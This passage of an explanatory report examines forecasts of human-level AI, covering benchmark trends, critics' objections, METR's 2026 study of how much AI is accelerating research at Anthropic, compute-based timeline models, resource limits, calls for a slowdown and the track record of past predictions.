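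These records are consistent with the Remote Labor Index. Companies can train a model by trial and error on anything a program can grade, and games and checkable mathematics are ideal for this, but no program can yet grade an animated advert reliably. How quickly AI systems master benchmarks is therefore a better guide to their progress in jobs with clear, checkable results than in work where only a client can judge whether it is good enough.

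### Arguments that current methods will fall short

Some prominent researchers think no amount of progress of this kind will lead to AGI. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026, according to the French outlet Alliancy. He wants machines to learn a world model instead, meaning an internal model of the physical world that lets them predict the results of their actions. He has also argued that models which produce one word at a time will inevitably go wrong on long answers, because each word adds to the risk of a fatal error.

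This assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, which has become much less true. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts and found that in 12 of 31 cases GPT-4 had kept repeating an action that didn't work, whereas the later model o1 did so in 2 of 32. Models could hardly have gone from four-minute tasks to 12-hour ones if every mistake made them fail. ARC-AGI-3 also counts against the broader claim, since a model that masters an unfamiliar game must have learned something about what its moves will do.

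LeCun's argument holds up better for work that depends on seeing and handling things. Models are still weak at operating software by sight and fail most of the 3D projects in the Remote Labor Index, and robots struggle with unfamiliar chores. This could be because language models lack a proper world model, or because they have had too little visual and physical data. There is no sign yet that scaling up today's methods can't close the gap, and if it did, LeCun would be wrong about the path to human-level AI.

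In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to the Mythos result by pointing out that 50% success is a low bar and that the chart looks less dramatic at 80%. That is true, but the 80% horizon has been doubling at about the same rate. Mythos's 80% horizon is roughly a fifth of its 50% horizon, which amounts to a delay of nine months if horizons double every four months. Marcus also attributes much of the recent improvement to tools such as code interpreters, and sees this as support for his long-held view that bigger language models alone would not be enough. He may be right about the science, but that makes little difference to when AI can do a job, because an employer would buy the model and its tools together.

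His objection is much stronger when the required success rate is higher. If the fitted curve for Mythos held at high success rates, the model's horizon would be about half an hour at 95% success and four minutes at 99%. Nobody knows whether it does. According to the METR note, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. So there is no measured trend to extrapolate for work in which a rare mistake has serious consequences.

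Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI is about a decade away, which would be the mid-2030s. One of his main reasons is that models lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. A model's internal settings stay the same after training, so it loses whatever it picks up during a task unless someone saves it as notes.

Engineers can supply some of this memory from outside the model. On ARC-AGI-3, letting GPT-6 Astra keep its reasoning between moves raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9%. But that memory covers a single game, whereas an employee builds up knowledge of customers, colleagues and past mistakes over years. METR's repair experiment suggests such knowledge matters a great deal, since the AI agents performed like the contractors, who were far slower than the regular staff.

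None of the benchmarks above would measure progress on this problem, because every task starts from scratch. A better test would give an agent the same job for three months, then compare its work with that of a fresh copy of the same model given only the job's written instructions. If the experienced agent did no better, Karpathy's objection would still hold, no matter how long the time horizon had become.

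## Evidence from inside AI companies that AI speeds up its own development

Extrapolating a time horizon at a constant doubling time assumes that AI research continues at its past pace. If AI systems speed up the work of improving AI, the forecast dates will be too late, and the error will be larger for forecasts further ahead. Ten doublings at four months each take 40 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the same ten would take 26 months, and in theory even an unlimited number would fit within 40 months. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which many years of progress at the current rate happen within months. Whether AI speeds up its own development therefore matters far more to a forecast of AGI in the 2040s than to a forecast of month-long software tasks in 2027.

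AI companies have the best data on whether AI is speeding up its own development, but they publish little of it. Until November 2026, when METR reported on 11 weeks inside Anthropic, outsiders had to rely mostly on the companies' own statements.

### Why faster coding need not mean faster progress

Suppose a research project at an AI company takes 20 days. The researcher spends eight days writing code, waits eight days for experiments to run, and spends four deciding what to test and making sense of the results. An AI that doubles her coding speed saves four days, so she gets through 1.25 times as much research. In general, if coding takes up a share $s$ of the time and becomes $k$ times as fast, research speeds up by a factor of

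$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

With $s = 0.4$, even instant coding would make research only 1.67 times as fast.

Coding speed has doubled, but the models are improving perhaps a tenth faster. If half of their improvement comes from bigger training runs, whose growth depends on chips and money, then 25% faster research raises the overall rate of progress by 12.5%. The increase is smaller if researchers were already testing their best ideas first.

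However, faster coding changes which experiments people attempt. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip ideas that took a day or two to implement and now try far more of them.

### What companies and their staff report

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 trial (abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*), 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had made them 19% slower. More recent models do speed programmers up, according to METR (2026), but this kind of trial has become unreliable. Some programmers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study, which probably made the measured gain too small.

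Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code in May and that its engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day as before. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. *My picture of the present in AI*, a blog post from early 2026, gave a much lower outside estimate, that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic had sped up about 1.6 times. When Anthropic appeared to endorse a fourfold productivity gain from its model Mythos, the AI safety research group Redwood Research responded with *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It argued that, taken literally, the claim meant AI help was worth as much as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood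 thought this very unlikely.

Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Its own models made the ratings, so any tendency to overrate Claude's role would inflate the result. The bar for "leading" does seem high, because the share was under 1% in February even though Anthropic's engineers had reported in 2025 that they could fully delegate up to 20% of their work, mostly the tedious parts (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*).

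If the index measures shares of working time, and Claude did its 26% instantly while the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger speed-up would have to come from AI helping with work that people still lead. Extrapolating from the index, the writer Benjamin Todd projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Six months of data are a weak basis for that projection. The work that Claude takes on last will probably be the hardest to automate, and it could delay everything else.

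OpenAI made a similar claim on 6 September. In "Research acceleration", it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. This too was the company's own measurement. Help Net Security reported that month that over half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

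### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 people and studied data on training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores. The scores covered unreleased models, including three that finished training between July and October. METR did not ask to try those models itself.

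To measure progress, METR used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
| METR's main analysis, with those models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
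| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

In the main analysis, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Alternative assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

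Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's scores before October 2025 may have understated how capable its earlier models were, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first would make the acceleration look too large. If the true figure is 1.4, understating the earlier rate by about a quarter would be enough to produce 1.9.

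METR's overall judgement draws on more than the index and was not unanimous. It covers only well-specified tasks, which a program or model can grade. The index could also understate progress on AI research in particular. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Model 2, one of the unreleased models, was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on AECI, or about a month of progress, but did much better on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers.

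### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If progress is now twice as fast as before, removing AI's share of the increase would leave it at 1.2 times the old rate, so AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is a large effect, but well below what the staff's own accounts suggest.

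In informal polls on the messaging service Slack in October, Anthropic's employees used emoji to report that its most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little effort and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's rate of progress. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

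The twelvefold figure could be accurate even if research as a whole only doubled in speed. By the formula above, this would happen if people's own work took up 55% of a project and waiting for experiments took up the other 45%, and only the work became 12 times as fast.

The interviews support a smaller role for AI than the polls do. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. So far, AI has contributed to the speed-up mainly by assisting people. METR concluded that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life".

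### The redacted evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

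Both reasons are plausible, but the two estimates are not equally well supported. The 1.9 is a statistical result with a published range of alternatives, while the 80% is the opinion of well-informed people about evidence that outsiders cannot examine. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models and decides whether METR gets similar access again. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

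Outside access revealed that AI may have come closer to doubling the pace of Anthropic's research than the company's public wording suggested. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in such estimates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

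### Will the speed-up feed on itself?

A single doubling in the rate of progress does not mean that the rate will keep rising. Suppose each step of improvement makes research $m$ times as fast, while the next step needs $d$ times as much work because the easier ideas are gone. If the first step takes time $T$, step $n$ takes

$$T\left(\frac{d}{m}\right)^{n-1}$$

If AI speeds up research by 30% per step and each step needs 20% more work, every step takes about 8% less time than the last, and progress accelerates without extra staff or chips. If the speedup is 20% and each step needs 30% more work, every step takes about 8% longer, even though AI still helps a great deal. People who expect weak feedback think $d$ is large, or that $m$ will stop growing once researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments. People who expect strong feedback reply that AI can also design cheaper experiments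 and choose better ones.

METR's study suggests that AI is speeding up research substantially, but it doesn't show which of the two numbers is larger, because Anthropic was also adding staff and computing power.

Several published doubts predate the study. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These models were already in use during much of METR's baseline period, so their arrival alone does not explain a further rise after October 2025. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubted that faster research at Anthropic caused the jump at Mythos. He preferred other explanations, including that Mythos was about five times larger than earlier models, an increase that would be hard to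 repeat at the same pace. Anthropic's later models and METR's finding on compute make a one-off jump less likely.

Naam's reading of OpenAI's data is harder to dismiss. In September he described results on the company's real research tasks as flat, and he found that its internal time horizon was still growing slowly in October. If AI were speeding up its own development everywhere, we would expect some sign of it in this data. But Naam's data and METR's cover different companies, and the acceleration may be real on tasks that a program can grade but weak on others. That would still matter for AI research, much of which has measurable results, such as whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate.

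An experiment from July 2026 fits that division. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the results in both cases. Repeating one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two cases are a small sample, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models, but METR's interviews in the autumn also suggested that AI was more an assistant than an independent researcher.

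METR saw no sign that algorithms, data or computing power would block further progress in the next 12 months, and it considers even faster acceleration a significant risk. It isn't confident in this assessment, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

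## Models that calculate a date for human-level AI

Doubling the pace of AI research brings human-level AI closer, but forecasters can't calculate by how much without also knowing how much today's systems still have to improve. Several groups have built mathematical models that estimate the remaining improvement and use it to calculate a date.

### The basic calculation

Most of these models measure progress in effective compute, the computation used to train a system multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If a new algorithm gets the same result from a third of the computation, effective compute triples without any new chips. Let $C$ be the effective compute of today's best system, $R$ the amount that human-level AI would need, and $g$ the factor by which effective compute grows each year. The wait in years is

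$$t = \frac{\log(R/C)}{\log g}$$

Suppose human-level AI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. If companies use five times as much computation each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and reaches that level in about 2.6 years. If algorithms instead become six times as efficient each year, effective compute grows thirtyfold a year and reaches it in 2.0 years.

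| Shortfall in effective compute | Years at fifteenfold growth | Years at thirtyfold growth | Years at threefold growth (better algorithms only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.9 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 times | 2.6 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| 1 million times | 5.1 | 4.1 | 12.6 |
| 1 billion times | 7.7 | 6.1 | 18.9 |

If the gap is a thousandfold, choosing one of the two fast growth rates over the other changes the date by about half a year. If the gap is a millionfold, the date is at least two years later at either rate. If the gap could be anywhere from tenfold to a billionfold, the possible dates span about seven years at fifteenfold growth, and 17 years if the supply of computation stops growing. Most of the disagreement between models is therefore about $R$, which nobody can measure directly.

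### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated $R$ for "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. Because humans are the only known example of human-level intelligence, she used six biological anchors, each a different way to estimate the computation needed to produce something like a human mind.

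The lifetime anchor is the computation one brain does while growing up. At $10^{15}$ operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 30 years, that is $10^{24}$ operations, before any allowance for machines learning less efficiently than children. The evolution anchor is the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, about $10^{41}$ operations. Four other anchors fall between these two. One is based on the size of the human genome, and the other three are based on training a neural network that does about as much computation as a brain. Those three differ in how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did.

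Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined the result with forecasts of chip prices, budgets and algorithms. Her median was 2050, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). In 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

The main objection is that the brain may be a poor guide to what a machine needs, just as a bird's energy use is a poor guide to an airliner's. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that a new method could change the requirement by a large and unpredictable factor. The anchors also span 17 powers of ten, so the median depends heavily on weights that Cotra had to choose by judgement. Hans Moravec, who used brain comparisons earlier, predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, and in 1999 that it would arrive by 2040.

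Having enough computation also doesn't guarantee that anyone knows how to use it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts GPT-4's training at $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. That is 20 times the unadjusted lifetime anchor, yet GPT-4 was far from human level.

### Adding automation of research

In Cotra's model, AI does not speed up its own development. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE keep the brain-based requirement but add this feedback. They divide AI research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute a system needs to do all of them than to do the first 20%. As AI takes over tasks, research gets more labour, which improves the algorithms and so allows AI to take over further tasks. In a common form of the growth equation that such models use, software efficiency $A$ improves at the rate

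$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = k\,\frac{S^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

where $S$ is the total research effort, $\lambda$ is how much extra effort helps and $\beta$ is how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, so that $S$ grows in proportion to $A$, progress keeps speeding up only when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$.

Even moderate feedback can shorten the time needed to close a gap. A ten-thousandfold gap takes 3.4 years to close if growth stays at fifteenfold a year. It takes 2.4 years if the pace, measured in powers of ten per year, rises steadily to twice its starting level as the gap closes.

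GATE also models the wider economy, where automation raises output and gives investors more money to spend on chips. Its median settings give a date of 2034. Davidson's model gave 2040 with his own settings, but computation and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. AI Futures Project says that updating his model for this moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### The steps of the AI Futures Model

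AI Futures Project estimates the requirement from AI's performance on real tasks instead of from the brain. Its model, first published in December 2025, follows two skills. One is coding. The other is research taste, which means choosing good directions, picking the right experiments and learning from the results. The model calculates dates for a series of milestones:

- an automated coder, at which point the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software;
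- a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which matches the best human researchers' taste as well, so the company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones;
- "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The original model estimated when the automated coder would arrive by extending METR's time-horizon trend until it reached a length that seemed sufficient. But nobody knows what length is sufficient. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, first assumed three years of human work at 80% success, but cut this to one year after Claude Opus 4.6 greatly impressed him. The shape of the trend affects the date more. He assumed that doublings would get faster, and calculated that a constant doubling time would have made his date five years later, 2034.

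In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. The wait is then

$$5 \log_2\left(\frac{20-1}{2-1}\right) \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

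which leads to May 2028. The current uplift is uncertain, though. Kokotajlo's lower bound was 1.04, from a METR experiment that probably understated the gain. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

The time from automated coder to SAR depends on how good AI's research taste is at the start, how fast it improves, and how much research has to wait for computing power to run experiments. In the median case in December 2025, each doubling of research speed after SAR would take 20% longer than the one before if better taste were the only input. In 38% of the simulations, the doublings got faster. The model also includes growth in the supply of chips, which can keep progress going in either case.

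The project says that only some of the model's inputs come from data and that the rest are guesses. It also calls the conversion from skill at AI research to general ability "very rough". The model's dates are therefore less reliable for a machine that could do every professional's mental work than for one that could write an AI company's code.

### How the dates moved

Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but his median had moved to 2028 before the scenario *AI 2027* was published. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the team kept 2027 partly because "it would be annoying to change". The scenario led many readers to think that its authors expected AGI in 2027. The project's later forecasts cover different milestones, so dates in the table are comparable only if they are for the same milestone. In the forecasts from 2025 and January 2026, "AGI" means top-expert-dominating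 AI. Those dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), and the first automated-coder dates come from its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
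| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The ranges around the medians are wide. In August, Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

Both forecasters moved their AGI dates later during 2025. Several newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. In Japan, 一色 (2026) reported a delay of about four years and attributed it to the new model's treatment of power shortages, slow data-centre construction and limited chip supply. The project attributes less of the delay to physical limits. With every input at its median, the date for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the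 automated coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a lower estimate of AI's effect on research before coding is fully automated. The old model left out diminishing returns and contained a bug. Slower growth in chips and staff, the computing power needed for experiments, and new estimates of other inputs each added about a year.

In 2026 the dates moved earlier again, at first because coding agents improved faster than the project had expected. The largest change came in November, after METR's study of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now say that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

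### A speed-up the model had made very unlikely

METR's estimates imply that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Either the model badly underestimated how much AI would help with research before automating it fully, or METR's estimate is too high.

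Someone who fully trusted the August model should still have doubted METR's estimate. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting such a result if the true speed-up was at least 1.7, and a 10% chance if it was smaller. The probability that the speed-up was that large would then rise only from 4% to 20%. The authors changed their minds much more than that, which makes sense only if they also lost confidence in the model. Losing confidence in it was reasonable, because many of its inputs were guesses, but that should also reduce confidence in the dates they now calculate with it.

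The two-year delay that the project attributed to weaker early automation now looks like an overcorrection. The speed-up that Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's study is five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. They have several ideas about where the model went wrong but no firm conclusion, and they published quickly because they considered the matter urgent.

They calculated new dates for SAR in several ways:

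| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the gain in research speed per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | late 2027 |
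| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

The February date deserves the least weight. It comes from the small fraction of simulations that matched METR's finding, and these tend to have extreme values for other inputs too. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later. The four simpler methods leave out further acceleration, so their dates could be too late.

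The agreement between methods is also weaker support than it looks, because they rely heavily on the same few months of evidence from Anthropic, some of it reported by its own staff or hidden from outsiders. In August, Lifland and colleagues were encouraged that three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, but METR's report surprised them three months later. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent institutions test influential AI forecasting models as rigorously as others test climate models, and compare their predictions with what happens.

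### Limits on chips, money, power and data

The most direct argument for later dates is that companies can't keep increasing computation so quickly. If the largest training run uses four times as much computation each year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much, the run's cost nearly triples annually. A $1 billion run would cost about $190 billion after five years and $1.6 trillion, roughly a twentieth of American GDP, after seven. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so physical limits could slow growth before companies run out of money. If computation stopped growing, the thousandfold gap in the first example would take 6.3 years to close instead of 2.6. It would probably take even longer, because researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms.

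The philosopher Toby Ord, who writes about AI and computing power, expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. In December 2025, Kokotajlo gave one possible reason for a slowdown. Much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and companies had started by spending very little on it. While reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget, a company can increase it tenfold by spending 9% more in total. Once it takes up half, a tenfold increase makes the whole budget 5.5 times as large. So far the slowdown has not appeared in METR's time horizons, which continued their fast trend into 2026, but the argument gets stronger as reinforcement learning takes up more of the budget.

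Limits on computation affect forecasts of dates in the 2030s much more than a forecast of SAR in 2027. Most of the chips and power stations for 2027 already exist or are under construction, so if AI companies need only a year or two to close the gap, they may do so before growth in computation slows. If the gap is much larger than Lifland and colleagues think, the limits will apply before AI reaches human level, and the wait could be several times longer.

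Data could be a limit too. The AI Futures Model assumes training data improves in step with algorithms. In 2025, Lifland thought this was probably too optimistic, which was one reason he set his automated-coder date well after the model's.

### Limits on research itself

The economist Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's finding is not evidence about the step from SAR to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from hospitals, courts or building sites, and might be unable to collect it quickly. Because the project itself calls its conversion to general ability very rough, this is a strong objection to the 35–65% forecast, though not to an early date for SAR.

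Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but not in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. He calculates that if computing power for experiments had grown at twice its usual rate, this alone would have made progress 1.24 times as fast.

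This challenges METR less than it may seem to, because METR's central estimate already allows for causes other than AI to have raised the pace to about 1.2 times the old rate. Extra experiments alone would account for that increase, so AI's share has to shrink only if hiring or something else also helped. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thinks a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

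His other evidence is a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep its best AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this is equivalent to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. The true effect is probably higher than 12%, as Tadepalli accepts, because the survey leaves out the benefit researchers already got from GPT-5.2, and OpenAI's researchers may benefit less from AI than Anthropic's.

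The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* contrasts their work with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within a few years by trying a huge number of approaches. The comparison is good for small, cheap experiments but weaker for ideas that researchers can test only in a large training run. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, while such a run may occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

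### A deliberate slowdown

The dates Lifland and colleagues have given since August assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows. They hope companies will go slower, because they don't think AI companies are on track to make an SAR safe. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments or companies do pause development, 2027 could pass without an SAR and without testing the forecast.

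OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 to improve security and run more safety tests, but a pause like that delays only one company. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) explains that longer pauses are hard for a company to make alone because its rivals can use the time to win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. A delay of a year or more would probably need enforceable rules that cover all the leading companies.

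### Reactions in November 2026

Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier after METR's report, though not all by as much as AI Futures Project. According to the blogger Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Zvi puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. Unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

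Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on its study, has repeatedly found her forecasts too cautious. In January 2026 she expected the best 50% time horizon to be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, and she called her forecasts for software much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). After the report on Anthropic, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That extrapolation is not her median forecast.

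Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and formerly led safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave three public lectures that month. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he expects AI to start improving much faster within a year or two and argues for slowing down now. Mother Jones reports in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) that even in the AI safety community, most people think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

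These opinions are not independent. Cotra and Christiano are married, and Cotra thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for commenting on her post. They were also reacting to the same report, so if METR overestimated AI's contribution, most of them will have moved their dates too far in the same direction. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but became less convinced within about two weeks. He still expects AI to speed up research, but does not think superintelligence is likely in 2027.

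## How earlier predictions turned out

People have long predicted when machines would do human work, and many of the predicted dates have passed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable within 20 years of "doing any work a man can do". By 1985, machines could do very little of the work that people did.

Many later forecasts are harder to score, partly because critics often use job counts to test claims about what software can do. The table judges each forecast by whether the event the forecaster named had happened by the latest date they gave. That event may be a capability, its deployment or the displacement of workers. AI Forecast Ledger's website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also covers several of the recent claims, though some of its verdicts differ from the table's.

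| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Kind | Latest date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines able to do any human work | Capability | 1985 | Missed |
| Sergey Brin (Google), 2012 | Ordinary people can ride in self-driving cars | Deployment | 2017 | About three years late |
| Elon Musk (Tesla), 2015 | "Complete autonomy" | Capability | End of 2017 | Missed |
| Ford, 2016 | Robotaxi with no steering wheel in service | Deployment | 2021 | Missed |
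| John Zimmer (Lyft), 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars | Deployment | 2021 | Missed |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning better than radiologists | Capability | November 2026 | Missed overall, met on some narrow tasks |
| Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | Deployment | 2020 | Missed |
| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | Capability | 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" | Deployment | 2025 | Depends on wording |
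| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | Deployment | September 2025 | Missed |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Capability | Early 2027 | Open |
| Amodei, 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs | Displacement | 2030 | Open |

### Hinton on radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, Hinton said, "People should stop training radiologists now," because he thought deep learning was clearly "going to do better than radiologists" within five years. The New Republic also quotes his next sentence, which many retellings leave out: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." His prediction therefore had a range of five to ten years, which ended in November 2026.

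Gans, who was there when Hinton made his prediction, separates the prediction that AI would do the diagnosing from the advice to stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger marks the prediction as missed because the number of radiologists grew, but that is the wrong test because the prediction was about what AI could do. According to Stempniak's *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

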